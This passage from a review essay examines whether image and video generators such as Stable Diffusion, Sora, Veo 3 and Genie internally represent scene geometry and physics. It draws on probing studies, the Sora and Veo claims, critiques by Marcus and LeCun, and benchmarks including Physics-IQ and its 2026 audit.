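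They measured the overlap between the predicted object A and the labelled object B with the Dice coefficient, 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), which is 1 when they match exactly and 0 when they don't overlap. For depth, they used the root-mean-square error.

| Activations from | Object overlap, step 5 | Object overlap, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising network | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
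| Autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Denoising network with random weights | not reported | 0.30 | not reported | 0.95 |

The probe's squared error was only about a quarter as large on the trained network as on the network with random weights, so the probe's own fitting does not explain most of its success. Probes on the autoencoder recovered depth poorly even at the end of generation, so the depth was not simply available in the latent.

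The layout also appeared early. The probes could outline the main object at step 2, and their scores had almost levelled off by step 5, when the decoded picture still looked like noise to a person. For one image of a hotel room, the off-the-shelf depth network failed on the unfinished picture until step 11.

To test whether the generator used this information, Chen and colleagues shifted the outline of the main object by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically in a 512-pixel image. They then adjusted the activations in the first five steps until the probe's output matched the shifted outline, keeping the prompt and starting noise the same. Over 1,855 trials, the object in the new image overlapped the shifted outline with a median Dice coefficient of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original object. That baseline is high because the objects were large. For example, a square 300 pixels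 wide still covers 42% of its old area after moving 105 pixels sideways and 105 down. In a similar experiment with shifted depth maps, the median error fell from 1.02 to 0.63.

This is good evidence that the generator uses an early layout to produce the picture. The researchers compared their intervention with no intervention, rather than with a random one of equal size, so the changes may also have disturbed other properties. But random disturbance wouldn't explain why objects moved towards the positions the researchers had chosen.

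However, the interventions test only coarse geometry. Moving an object sideways doesn't test whether its edges still point to the correct vanishing point. In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues added a second object to the depth map and pushed it further away. In some pictures it became blurred, and in one it also became smaller. But they had already shrunk it in the depth map to match perspective, so its smaller size in the picture doesn't show that the generator had a rule connecting size with distance.

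### Surface orientation, colour and shading

Bhattad et al. (2023), in *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*, found similar information in StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network. StyleGAN computes an image G(w) from a list of numbers w. Without changing the network's weights, they found a single offset d such that G(w + d) is a depth map of G(w) for any w. Other offsets produced maps of surface normals (the direction each surface faces), albedo (the surface's own colour without the lighting) and shading.

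Bhattad and colleagues tested whether a search like this could turn StyleGAN into almost any image-processing tool. They looked for an offset that would swap the left and right halves of a picture and found none.

StyleGAN's depth maps differed from those of ZoeDepth, a dedicated depth network, by 0.102 on average. Four other depth predictors differed from ZoeDepth by 0.124 to 0.139. The smaller difference doesn't show that StyleGAN's depth was more accurate, because the search had used ZoeDepth's maps as its target. StyleGAN did worse than the dedicated networks on normals, with an error of 0.083 compared with about 0.050.

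Albedo and shading should multiply to give the original image. In StyleGAN they nearly did, even though separate searches found them. This suggests some agreement between different properties of one scene, although both searches took their targets from the same decomposition method.

In *Generative Models*, Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023) extended the search to several types of generator. They added small adapters to the networks, replacing a weight matrix W with W + UV, where U and V are thin matrices with few numbers to train. For Stable Diffusion, the adapters increased the parameter count by 0.17%, and 4,000 labelled images gave the best results. On real photographs with measured geometry, the adapted generator had a lower median error for surface normals than Omnidata-v2, the dedicated network that had supplied its training labels (12.5° compared with 13.4°), but a slightly higher mean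 error (20.3° compared with 18.9°).

The same adapters gave poor results on a network with random weights, so they depended on what the generator had already learned. Generators that made better images also tended to give better maps. Across three face generators, the mean error for surface normals fell from 20.0° to 16.9° to 15.3° as image quality improved.

Still, an adapter changes the network, so it is weaker evidence about the original than a linear probe. The linear probe reached only 28.5° on the same task. DINOv2, a network that analyses images but doesn't generate them, reached a median of 13.7° with a similar adapter, so general visual features may be enough to learn the task quickly. Du and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how generators use the information when they make images.

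Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, used annotated regions in real photographs rather than labels from other networks. They trained linear classifiers to answer yes-or-no questions about pairs of regions. The table gives AUCs for three networks, including VQGAN, an older generator.

| Question about two regions | Stable Diffusion | DINOv2 | VQGAN |
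|---|---|---|---|
| Are they on the same plane? | 0.963 | 0.945 | 0.813 |
| Are they on perpendicular planes? | 0.860 | 0.821 | 0.620 |
| Are they the same material? | 0.836 | 0.835 | 0.655 |
| Does one support the other? | 0.921 | 0.928 | 0.841 |
| Are they an object and its shadow? | 0.954 | 0.958 | 0.890 |
| Are they parts of one partly hidden object? | 0.848 | 0.844 | 0.784 |
| Is the first further away? | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.918 |

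The highest scores come from easy questions. Zhan and colleagues compared depths only when one region was at least 1.2 times as far away as the other, and even VQGAN reached 0.918. A shadow usually touches its object, so a classifier could do well on the shadow question from nearness alone. The question about perpendicular planes separates the networks more clearly, but it also leaves out small errors, because the pairs that counted as not perpendicular were at least 30° away from a right angle. A network could score well on all these questions and still draw a countertop several degrees out of line with the floor.

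### How good depth can coexist with bad perspective

With exact depth, correct perspective would follow. Suppose the points of a flat surface satisfy aX + bY + cZ = d. In the pinhole camera of the previous section, X = xZ/f and Y = yZ/f, so

1/Z = (a·x + b·y + c·f) / (d·f)

The inverse depth, 1/Z, therefore changes at a constant rate across the image and reaches zero on the surface's vanishing line, where a·x + b·y + c·f = 0. A floor and a countertop are parallel, so in an exact depth map their inverse depths would reach zero on the same line.

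Small depth errors are enough to make the floor and the countertop imply different horizons. Suppose the floor's inverse depth falls from 1 at the bottom of the picture to 0 at a horizon 250 pixels higher. If every value is 0.05 too high, the implied horizon moves up by 12.5 pixels. An opposite error on the countertop would move its horizon down and widen the gap. Everything in the room would still be in the right order from near to far, and a depth probe would score well, but the picture would fail Farid's test.

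The errors that the 2023 studies measured were larger than this. If the camera is level and the focal length is 1,000 pixels, tilting the floor's normal by 12.5° towards or away from the camera moves the horizon by about 220 pixels. The generator's own geometry could be more precise, because errors at single pixels can average out over a floor and an adapter may recover less than the network represents, but these studies don't show that it is. The best depth probes in Stable Diffusion also worked on a grid of 16 × 16 cells, each covering 32 × 32 pixels of the picture. An edge 200 pixels long that points 3° in the wrong direction ends up only about 10 pixels off, a third of a cell's width.

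The training objective is a plausible reason for the difference. It sums squared errors over the whole latent. A sofa at the wrong distance has the wrong size and covers the wrong parts of the room, which affects many numbers, while a countertop edge that is a few pixels off affects only a narrow strip. No term compares the vanishing points of different edges, so training rewards a sensible layout much more strongly than exact alignment. The order of denoising may add to the problem. Chen and colleagues couldn't effectively move an object by intervening in the later steps, which suggests that those steps mostly fill in detail within a fixed layout.

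A probe can also succeed when the layout is geometrically wrong. Chen and colleagues took their depth labels from the generated images, so a successful probe shows that the activations match the picture as drawn, including its mistakes. Okumura and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to repair buildings with an earlier method that relies on depth maps. They had to estimate the maps from the faulty pictures, and the repaired outlines stayed close to the distorted ones.

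On this account, Stable Diffusion used a rough representation of the scene that wasn't coherent enough to keep every edge consistent with one camera. Alternatively, the network may have represented the geometry more precisely and lost precision when it rendered the details. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare the vanishing points read out from the activations with those in the finished picture.

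### Newer generators and corrected vanishing points

The four studies of internal geometry are three years old, and Stable Diffusion v1 and StyleGAN are far behind current generators. More recent evidence comes mainly from outputs. The shadow experiments by Morita and colleagues suggest that newer image generators still use coarse information about a scene that other AI systems have trouble recovering. Morita and colleagues showed the photographs with missing shadows to 21 vision-language models and asked whether each shadow should fall to the left, downwards or to the right. The best model, Gemini-3.1-pro, scored 50.8%, compared with 33.3% for chance and 85.7% for people. When the models had to choose between a correct shadow and a mirrored one, the best score was 63.0%, compared with 90.9% for people. A vision-language model did considerably better when it could first have the editor FLUX.1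 Kontext draw the missing shadow and then read the shadow's direction from the result. The low scores are another reason to distrust vision-language models as automatic judges.

For exact alignment, the most direct experiment is ControlVP, the system that Okumura and colleagues built to correct vanishing points. They extended Stable Diffusion v2.1 and trained it on about 50,000 street views of London with known vanishing points, using the error

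total error = usual error + λ × vanishing-point error

where λ sets the weight of the new term. For each vanishing point, the new term adds up the strength of all edges that point almost exactly towards it. It does this for the real photograph and for the network's prediction, and penalises the squared difference. To correct a picture, a user marks the desired vanishing point, the faulty outline of a building and the correct one. The system then repaints the area between the outlines.

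Okumura and colleagues counted how often an automatic detector found a vanishing point within 3° of the user's target. Their system raised the share from 61.0% to 73.1% for 250 images from Stable Diffusion v2.1, from 70.0% to 77.2% for 50 images from FLUX.1-dev, and from 76.0% to 88.6% for 50 images from PixArt-α. On the Stable Diffusion images, ordinary repainting without guidance reached 64.3%, and the same system trained without an explicit penalty for misalignment reached 67.8%. The penalty therefore helped, which supports the view that the usual training objective enforces alignment only weakly.

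The figures before correction don't show how often these generators make mistakes, because Okumura and colleagues built the collection to study inconsistent vanishing points. The measure also counts only the detected vanishing point closest to the target, so a picture with a stray edge can still pass. The user supplies the geometry that the generator got wrong. Okumura and colleagues argue that some such input is necessary, because a single picture doesn't determine which edges are parallel in the scene.

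Sarkar and colleagues speculated that generators would need structural innovation, not just more data, to get perspective right, because parts of a picture that are far apart have to agree in fine detail. In Rückerl's tests, Qwen-Image-Edit came close to getting perspective right for floors. Those tests don't show whether the improvement came from more data, a larger network or a different architecture, so they neither confirm nor refute the speculation.

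## OpenAI's claim that video generators simulate the world

A video can break rules about how things move and change, as well as the rules of geometry and lighting that a still picture can break. The companies that build video generators have claimed that their models are learning the rules of movement and change too. On 15 February 2024, OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* presented Sora, which could produce up to a minute of high-definition video. OpenAI concluded that scaling up such models was a promising path towards general-purpose simulators of the physical world. Sora's launch page called it a foundation for models that can "understand and simulate the real world".

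### What the Sora report offered as evidence

OpenAI's evidence consisted of example videos. In some, the camera moves while people and objects keep their places in three-dimensional space, which is harder to get right than perspective in a single picture. If a pinhole camera moves sideways by a distance B, a stationary point at depth Z shifts across the image by f·B/Z pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000 pixels and a movement of 10 centimetres, a chair 2 metres away shifts by 50 pixels and a wall 5 metres away by 20. A generator that gets these shifts right for every object must encode depth in some form. But OpenAI didn't measure any shifts, and a viewer can easily miss an error of a few pixels.

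OpenAI also reported that people, animals and objects often, though not always, persisted when they were hidden or left the frame. A generator that processes all the frames of a clip together can make a person look the same before and after the gap without tracking them while they are out of sight. The timing of a reappearance would be a better test. A ball that rolls behind a 3-metre-wide wall at a steady 2 metres per second should come out after 1.5 seconds, and doubling the width of the wall should double the delay.

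Some actions in Sora's videos left lasting marks, such as a painter's strokes on a canvas and a man's bite marks in a burger. OpenAI wrote only that Sora can "sometimes" do this. A version of GPT, OpenAI's language model, expanded users' short prompts into long captions before Sora received them, so the captions may have supplied part of the sequence of events.

Finally, prompts that mentioned the video game Minecraft produced footage of a player moving through the game while the world around them changed to match. No person controlled the player. Sora generated the player's moves and the world's responses together, so it could generate moves whose results were easy to draw.

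OpenAI argued that these abilities appeared without built-in assumptions about 3D space or objects and were "purely phenomena of scale", and that further scaling should therefore extend them. The report compares different amounts of training only once, using samples generated from the same prompts and starting noise at several stages. OpenAI found that the samples looked markedly better with more training, but didn't count how often objects persisted at each stage. Videos would also look better with more training if the model were only learning surface statistics.

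In the report, OpenAI acknowledged that Sora did not accurately model glass shattering and that food did not always change when someone ate it. It also reported that long videos became incoherent and that objects appeared from nowhere. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes another error in one of OpenAI's examples. In a video of two pirate ships fighting in a cup of coffee, the camera moves until the cup's rim is out of the frame, and the rim then emerges from the waves.

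### Sora 2 and the mistakes of an "internal agent"

OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) announced a successor that was better at "obeying the laws of physics". The examples included gymnastics routines and backflips on a paddleboard. OpenAI's most specific claim was that a missed basketball shot in Sora 2 rebounds off the backboard, whereas in earlier generators the ball might jump to the hoop because the prompt called for a basket.

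The announcement contains no measurements. Missed shots are common in sports footage, so a generator could learn to draw rebounds without learning any general rule for them. *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, the investment firm Sequoia Capital's summary of an interview with the developers, contains the stronger claim that the models are developing internal world simulators that respect physics, but better rebounds alone can't support that claim.

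OpenAI also wrote that Sora 2's remaining mistakes frequently appear to be those of an "internal agent" that the model implicitly simulates. If so, a video in which a gymnast stumbles may accurately depict a gymnast's mistake, without any error in the physics.

Researchers could test this if they decide in advance which errors a character could make. A basketball player can aim badly but can't change the ball's path after letting go. In free flight, gravity changes the ball's vertical speed by the same amount in every frame. At 24 frames per second, each frame's vertical movement differs from the last by 9.81/24² metres, or 1.7 centimetres. Slow motion or an unknown scale would change that number but keep it constant throughout the flight, if the camera is still and the ball stays roughly the same distance from it. A missed shot therefore fits OpenAI's interpretation if the number stays constant,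 but not if the ball swerves in mid-air.

Prompts could also vary the character's skill. Asking for a beginner instead of a professional should produce more misses but not more physically impossible trajectories. In scenes without a character, such as a ball rolling off a shelf, errors can't be a character's mistakes, so they would be evidence that the model gets the physics wrong.

Even if Sora 2 passed all of these tests, the results would show only that the missed shots in its videos obey the laws of physics. To show that the model represents a player who is trying to score, researchers would have to find the player's intention in its activations and change it. OpenAI's announcement reports neither kind of test, and the Sora product has been unavailable since 26 April 2026.

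### Veo 3 on tasks it was not trained for

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a more systematic case in September 2025, in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*. They tested whether video generators can solve visual problems that nobody trained them for, much as language models can with text. They gave Veo 3 a starting image and an instruction and had it generate eight-second clips. They analysed 18,384 videos. Of these, 744 were attempts at 62 tasks, 12 for each task, which the researchers judged themselves. The other 17,640, from Veo 3 and its predecessor Veo 2, covered seven tasks with numerical scores.

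All the physics was in the first group. The table converts some of the reported success rates into counts.

| What the video had to show | Successes in 12 attempts |
|---|---|
| A person lays a vase on its side | 12 |
| A glass sphere rolls through a room and refracts the view | 11 |
| A hand releases a rock in water | 10 |
| A person drapes a silk scarf over a vase | 8 |
| A hand releases a bottle cap in water | 7 |
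| Objects fall on Earth | 6 |
| Objects fall on the Moon | 6 |
| A Bunsen burner lights under a material | 3 |

Six successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 21% to 79%. The Moon task is the closest to an out-of-distribution test, but film of an Apollo 15 astronaut dropping a hammer and a feather on the Moon is widely available and may have been in the training data.

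The count also depends on what the judges accept as success. In 11 of 12 videos, a person used a tool to get a walnut out of an aquarium, but in 10 of those 11, something passed through the glass.

Wiedemer and colleagues also published failures. A falling glass didn't break and turned itself upright on the floor. Two colliding objects paused on impact, and then an invisible force seemed to push them together. A golf ball went through a vase neck too narrow for it. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had credited Veo 2 and Veo 3 with "a deep understanding of intuitive physics" when it announced another model.

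Veo 3 also could not turn a picture into a depth map; it only separated the foreground from the background. That failure is weak evidence about its internal representations, since a network's activations can carry depth information that the network can't output as a depth map when prompted.

For the scored tasks, the headline results are mostly the best of ten attempts. On 5 × 5 mazes, Veo 3 produced at least one valid solution for 78% of the mazes and Veo 2 for 14%. If every maze were equally hard and the attempts were independent, with probability p of success in each, then

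1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.78

and p would be about 14%. Real mazes differ in difficulty, so the average for a single attempt could be anything from 7.8%, if Veo 3 solved each of those mazes exactly once, to 78%, if it solved them every time. In a separate task with a cartoon mouse looking for cheese, it found a valid route in 2 of 12 attempts.

Random guessing can also score highly when ten attempts are allowed. In a counting task with one to nine animals, Veo 3 got the number right at least once in up to 93% of cases. Random guessing would do so in 1 − (8/9)¹⁰, or 69%, of cases.

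Someone who wants a solved maze can look through ten videos and keep the right one, but someone using a generator to predict what will happen can't, because they don't know which video is right. For a simulator, the success rate of a single attempt is therefore more relevant. Where the outcome is uncertain, the more relevant test is whether the spread of generated outcomes matches reality.

Wiedemer and colleagues argue that their results are a lower bound on what Veo 3 can do, because better prompts might improve them. When they asked Veo 3 to complete a random pattern symmetrically, its success rate on a single attempt ranged from 4% to 68% depending on the prompt's wording. This also means that an ordinary user may get much worse results than the published ones. A language model rewrites prompts before Veo receives them, and the researchers acknowledge that the language model probably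 solved some tasks, such as the Sudoku puzzles. For mazes, symmetry and robot navigation, they checked that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably find the answer from the image alone.

### Genie and looking back

Sora and Veo produce finished clips, but Google DeepMind's Genie models let a user move through a scene as the model generates it, so the user can turn away from an object and then check whether it is still there. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that Genie 2 retained parts of a world that were out of view and kept the world consistent for up to a minute. According to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state*, Genie 2 often went wrong much earlier.

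Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) claimed in *Genie 3* that the successor model's worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory that reaches back as far as one minute, or 1,440 frames at 24 frames per second. In their example, trees beside a building look the same whenever they come back into view. Heise's *Genie 3* describes another example, in which a character paints a wall and turns away, and the paint is still in the same place when she looks back.

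Genie 3 has no explicit 3D model of the scene. It generates each frame from the earlier frames and the user's actions, and Parker-Holder and Fruchter call its consistency an emergent capability. This consistency is good evidence that the model can retrieve what a place looked like and redraw it, possibly from a new angle. It is weaker evidence that the model tracks a state that changes by rules, because paint and trees should look the same after a minute anyway. A user could test for that by turning away from a bathtub with the tap running. If Genie tracked the state of the scene, the water would be higher when the user looked back, and higher still after a longer wait.

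Genie 4 followed on 27 October 2026. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. Google DeepMind's official page, *Genie 4*, gives around a minute of continuous interaction. Neither figure is longer than the "several minutes" claimed for Genie 3 in 2025, so the published numbers don't show a clear increase in how long scenes last.

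Google DeepMind also warns that objects and visual details can drift, especially in longer sessions, after several complex edits, or as the user moves around. Popular AI (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, collected examples that viewers spotted in the launch videos. A castle tower changed from square to round within about ten seconds, and a motorcyclist gained a helmet although the prompt specified none. Popular AI rightly adds that such errors don't prove that Genie 4 lacks an internal representation of space.

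Drift matters more in longer sessions because each frame builds on earlier ones, so errors accumulate. If a scene had a 1% chance of a lasting error each second, 55% of sessions would be error-free after one minute and 30% after two.

Genie 4 also gets help from a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gangwar explains that Gemini breaks complex events into steps, monitors the scene as Genie generates it and adjusts the steps. If smoke follows fire in a Genie 4 kitchen, the rule that fire produces smoke may therefore come from Gemini, so the sequence is poor evidence about what the video generator has learned.

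### Objections to predicting pixels

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI methods, rejects OpenAI's claim. In *No, Sora has not “learned physics”*, he points to people and animals that suddenly appear and disappear, and argues that this happens because Sora predicts pixels and does not compute the states of physical entities. In *Sora’s Surreal Physics*, he adds that most of these glitches don't occur in the training footage. He concludes that they come from the way the system reconstructs reality and that more data won't remove them.

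The first argument infers too much about what a model learns from how it learns. Stable Diffusion was trained only to remove noise, yet it used a rough layout of the scene. Determining whether Sora computes states would require examining its activations, which Marcus did not do.

His prediction that the glitches would be hard to fix has held up better. OpenAI admitted in February 2024 that Sora got shattering glass wrong, and in September 2025 Veo 3 still failed to show a falling glass breaking. Objects still drift in Genie 4. But Veo 3 solved far more mazes than Veo 2, which often made illegal moves early in a clip, so at least some errors become rarer in newer models. Google has not published enough about the two models to show whether data, size or a change of method explains the improvement.

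Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a different objection on X in the days after Sora's announcement. A text-to-video generator succeeds if it produces one plausible video out of an enormous number of possible ones. A world model has to predict what follows from one particular state and one particular action, and far fewer videos would be correct. This is a fair criticism of Sora's Minecraft footage, but it applies less to Genie, which has to respond to actions the user chooses.

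LeCun also considers it wasteful to predict every visual detail. Suppose a ball with a radius of 20 pixels crosses a 1280 × 720 frame while leaves moving in the wind fill a third of the picture. The leaves cover about 240 times as many pixels as the ball and contribute far more to the training error, though nobody can predict their exact movement. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, predicts an abstract description of future frames and can omit the leaves. Meta's V-JEPA models apply this design to video.

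Most current generators predict latents, but the latents have to reproduce the pixels, so much of the objection still applies. An older version of the objection was that predicting pixels produces blur. A network that can't know whether a ball will bounce left or right, and has to give a single answer, minimises its squared error by drawing a blur between the two. A denoising generator can avoid this because its random starting noise leads it to one outcome or the other. The remaining objection is about efficiency. If the ball contributes little to the error, a network may need much more data and computing power to learn how balls move, but nothing prevents it from learning this. An abstract predictor, however, risks leaving out something that later turns out to matter.

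### Predicting what happens next

Two benchmarks from 2026 come closer to the task LeCun described. Both give a generator a starting image and an instruction, then check what happens in the video.

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *WorldReasonBench*, compiled 436 cases, each with five to seven questions about the correct outcome and the steps leading to it. One AI model answers the questions from the video, and another compares its answers with the key. The score is

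score = A^0.8 × D^0.2

where A is the share of all answers that are correct and D is the average of the shares for questions about the order of events and about causes. A generator with A = 40% and D = 35% would score 38.9.

*VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) contains 810 cases from 27 tasks, such as untying a knot or finding a way through a maze. Each video's score for completing the task is multiplied by its score for following the task's rules. The rules score is the average of 1/(x + 1) across the rules, where x is the number of times the video breaks a given rule. A video that completes a task with two rules but breaks one of them once therefore gets (1 + 1/2)/2, or 75%.

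| Generator | WorldReasonBench | VGI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 39.8 | 51.0 |
| Veo 3.1 (Fast version in WorldReasonBench) | 35.3 | 32.0 |
| Sora 2 | 34.3 | 36.7 |
| Kling (version 3.0 in VGI-Bench) | 32.7 | 44.0 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 17.9 | 19.1 |
| Wan 2.2 | 17.5 | 21.6 |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 16.9 | not tested |

ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 came first on both, and the open models at the bottom of the table scored about half as high as the commercial ones, or lower. These scores don't directly measure how often the videos were physically correct. Much of WorldReasonBench is about social situations, logic or preserving text and data, although mechanics and changes of material were among the areas where models scored lowest. Middling scores are also partly because He and colleagues kept only tasks for which at least one model solved a sample case and at least one failed.

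The automatic judges are another source of error. Wu, Cui and colleagues gave their judge four frames per second, which can miss a brief collision, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answer key, with people checking a sample. Their introductory example also mistakenly treats a straight path as an error for an apple dropped from a branch. An apple released from rest falls in a straight line, and only a graph of its height against time is a parabola.

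WorldReasonBench also tested whether vague prompts caused the wrong answers. When the prompt described how the scene should change, Sora 2's share of correct answers rose from 35.1% to 45.4%, so more than half were still wrong.

He and colleagues also found that later denoising steps mostly refined an early guess at the answer and rarely corrected a mistake in it. This casts doubt on Wiedemer and colleagues' suggestion that a video generator reasons through a "chain of frames", as a language model reasons through written steps. If a generator works on all the frames together, it may settle on a rough ending before it has worked out the middle. A physics simulator can't do that, because it computes each state from the one before.

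### A useful simulator or a model of the laws

A simulator can be useful without representing the laws of physics. It only has to be accurate about what the task depends on, in the situations where people use it. An agent learning to find its way through rooms needs walls that stay in place, but it doesn't need billiard balls to collide correctly.

The evidence for usefulness in this sense is limited. Parker-Holder and Fruchter placed SIMA, an AI agent for 3D environments, in worlds made by Genie 3 and gave it goals, which it pursued by sending navigation commands. Genie 3 received the commands but not the goals, so it could not simply generate video of the agent succeeding. This shows that the worlds respond to actions well enough for an agent to move around in them, but not that what an agent learns there works elsewhere.

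Google DeepMind's robotics experiment with Genie 4 lacks that safeguard. Another model, Gemini 4 Argon, writes a plan for the robot, and Genie 4 receives the plan's steps as captions while it generates the scene. A generator that follows its captions may show the plan working even if a real robot would drop the object. This is the same problem as the basketball that jumps to the hoop. OpenAI's standard that a useful world simulator has to be able to model failure applies here too.

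NVIDIA presents its Cosmos models as "world foundation models" for developing robots and self-driving cars. In WorldReasonBench, Cosmos-Predict2.5 did no better than open generators not built for that purpose. This is evidence against Cosmos as a general simulator, but the benchmark includes few of the situations Cosmos is meant for, so the result is only weak evidence about its value for robots. Engineers could measure that value by comparing several robot control programs inside the simulator and checking whether the ones that do best there also do best on a real robot.

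None of this is enough to show that generators represent physical laws. Persistent scenes are some evidence that a generator has a state that can be read out, claim (a), and that it uses this state, claim (b), although nobody has confirmed either for Sora, Veo or Genie with probes or interventions. They are little evidence of general rules, claim (c). The companies' demonstrations rarely change one physical quantity, such as the height of a fall, and measure whether the outcome changes by the right amount. Tests against filmed experiments, such as Physics-IQ, at least compare a generated outcome with a real one.

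## Physics-IQ and the comparison with filmed experiments

Physics-IQ tests video generators against recordings of real experiments. Motamed, Culp and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025). They filmed 66 experiments in solid mechanics, fluid dynamics, optics, thermodynamics and magnetism. In one, a row of dominoes topples with a rubber duck standing in the middle. In others, a kettlebell or a piece of paper lands on a pillow. The team performed each experiment twice and recorded it with three fixed cameras, which gave 396 eight-second clips.

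The generator has to produce the last five seconds of a clip. Generators that accept video get the first three seconds. The others get only the final frame of those three seconds, which Motamed and colleagues chose by hand. In the domino clips, the first domino is already tipping in that frame but hasn't touched the second. Nearly all the generators also get a written description of the scene, which doesn't reveal the outcome.

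The unusual scenes are meant to make imitation harder. Footage of falling dominoes is common, but a duck rarely blocks the row, so a generator that reproduced typical footage would show the whole row falling.

### How the score works

A program marks the pixels where something moves in each frame. To compare where things moved in the real and generated clips, it takes the set R of pixels that moved at any time in the real clip and the same set G for the generated clip, and computes

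overlap = |R ∩ G| / |R ∪ G|

The overlap is the number of pixels where motion occurs in both the real and generated videos, divided by the number where it occurs in at least one. Suppose a real ball rolls across 10,000 pixels. If the generated ball follows the same path but stops after 6,000, the overlap is 6,000/10,000, or 0.60. If it covers the same 6,000 pixels and then veers off across 4,000 others, the overlap is 6,000/14,000, or 0.43.

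Physics-IQ combines four measures:

- spatial overlap (S), which uses the formula above
- spatiotemporal overlap (T), which compares the moving pixels frame by frame and averages the results
- weighted spatial overlap (W), which also counts how much of the time each pixel is in motion, so that a swinging pendulum differs from a ball that passes once
- mean squared error (E), the average squared difference between the pixel values of the two clips

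The spatiotemporal measure heavily penalizes small timing errors. If a ball 40 pixels wide rolls at 200 pixels per second, a generated ball that follows the same path 0.2 seconds late is a full width behind, and the two don't overlap in any frame where they move. Slow playback has the same effect. At the speed Gao and colleagues estimated for Veo-3.1-Fast, the generated ball would lose all overlap after about 0.6 seconds.

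Real experiments don't repeat exactly either. Averaged over the benchmark, two takes of one experiment have a spatial overlap of only 0.678, a spatiotemporal overlap of 0.535 and a weighted overlap of 0.577. Motamed and colleagues therefore divide each generator's average overlap by the average for two real takes. With asterisks for the values from real takes, the score is

score = 100 × [(S/S* + T/T* + W/W*)/3 − (E − E*)]

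Two real takes would score 100. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Measure | Two real takes | Generated and real | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial overlap | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Spatiotemporal overlap | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Weighted overlap | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Mean squared error | 0.002 | 0.008 | not used |

The three ratios average 0.50, and the error term subtracts 0.006, so the score is 49.4. The error is four times as large as for real takes, but it barely affects the score.

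### The 2025 results

Motamed and colleagues tested six generators, two of them with both kinds of input. They also measured how realistic the videos looked by showing Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model, pairs of real and generated clips and asking which was generated. If a generator's videos looked perfectly real, Gemini's accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

| Generator | Input | Physics-IQ score | Gemini spots the generated clip |
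|---|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet | video | 29.5 | 77.3% |
| Lumiere | video | 23.0 | 86.9% |
| Runway Gen 3 | image | 22.8 | 74.8% |
| VideoPoet | image | 20.3 | 85.4% |
| Lumiere | image | 19.0 | 79.8% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | image | 14.8 | 81.3% |
| Pika 1.0 | image | 13.0 | 80.5% |
| Sora | image | 10.0 | 55.6% |

These generators are now far out of date, but even then some got individual scenes right. VideoPoet plausibly showed paint being smeared across glass, but failed to show a ball dropping into a crate. Sora, which OpenAI had presented as a step towards simulating the physical world, came last. Motamed and colleagues report that its videos often cut to another view, although the prompt asked for a static camera, and that the measures penalise such cuts heavily.

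For the conference version of the paper, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026) also asked people which of two clips looked more physically plausible, after blurring all the clips to hide differences in resolution. People compared each generator's clips with real ones 25 times and preferred the generated clip at most twice. In comparisons between generators, they preferred VideoPoet with video input to Sora by 19 to 6, and they favoured the generator with the higher Physics-IQ score in three of the four pairings. So the score reflects something people recognise as plausible motion, at least when generators differ a lot.

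### Are realism and physics unrelated?

Motamed and colleagues concluded that physical understanding was unrelated to visual realism. Generators with more realistic videos tended to score lower on physics (r = −0.46, p = .249), but a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if the two were unrelated.

Eight data points are too few to establish that no relation exists. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.88 to +0.36, so the data are compatible with anything from a strong negative relation to a moderate positive one. With eight points, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.71 in either direction to be significant at the usual threshold. The points also aren't fully independent, since VideoPoet and Lumiere each appear twice.

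The result also depends heavily on Sora. Without it, the correlation computed from the table changes sign, to about +0.21. Sora's physics score was low partly because of cuts and camera movement, which aren't errors in physics. Motamed and colleagues also skipped the step that enlarges VideoPoet's and Lumiere's small videos, which may have distorted the realism figures by making those videos easier for Gemini to recognise.

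One of the paper's discussion sections has a weaker claim as its title, that visual realism doesn't imply physical understanding. One good example is enough to support that. For a scene in which a burning match goes into a glass of water, Runway Gen 3 generated frames that each looked realistic but formed an impossible sequence, in which a candle appeared from nowhere and the match lit it.

### The 2026 audit

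By 2026, developers were reporting Physics-IQ scores for new generators and designing methods to raise those scores. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked the benchmark itself. Two of them had worked on the original benchmark.

They found that 69 of the 198 prompts (34.8%) were unclear, and corrected them. Some contradicted the video. One prompt described a paintbrush turning on a rotating platform, but in the video the platform stood still and only the brush turned. Others left out necessary information. In one scene, a tennis ball rolls out of a pipe towards a rubber duck, and with the old prompt HunyuanVideo 1.5 made the ball stop early. The new prompt specifies that the ball rolls straight and hits the duck. That makes the test fairer, but the generator no longer has to predict whether the ball will reach the duck, only what happens when it does.

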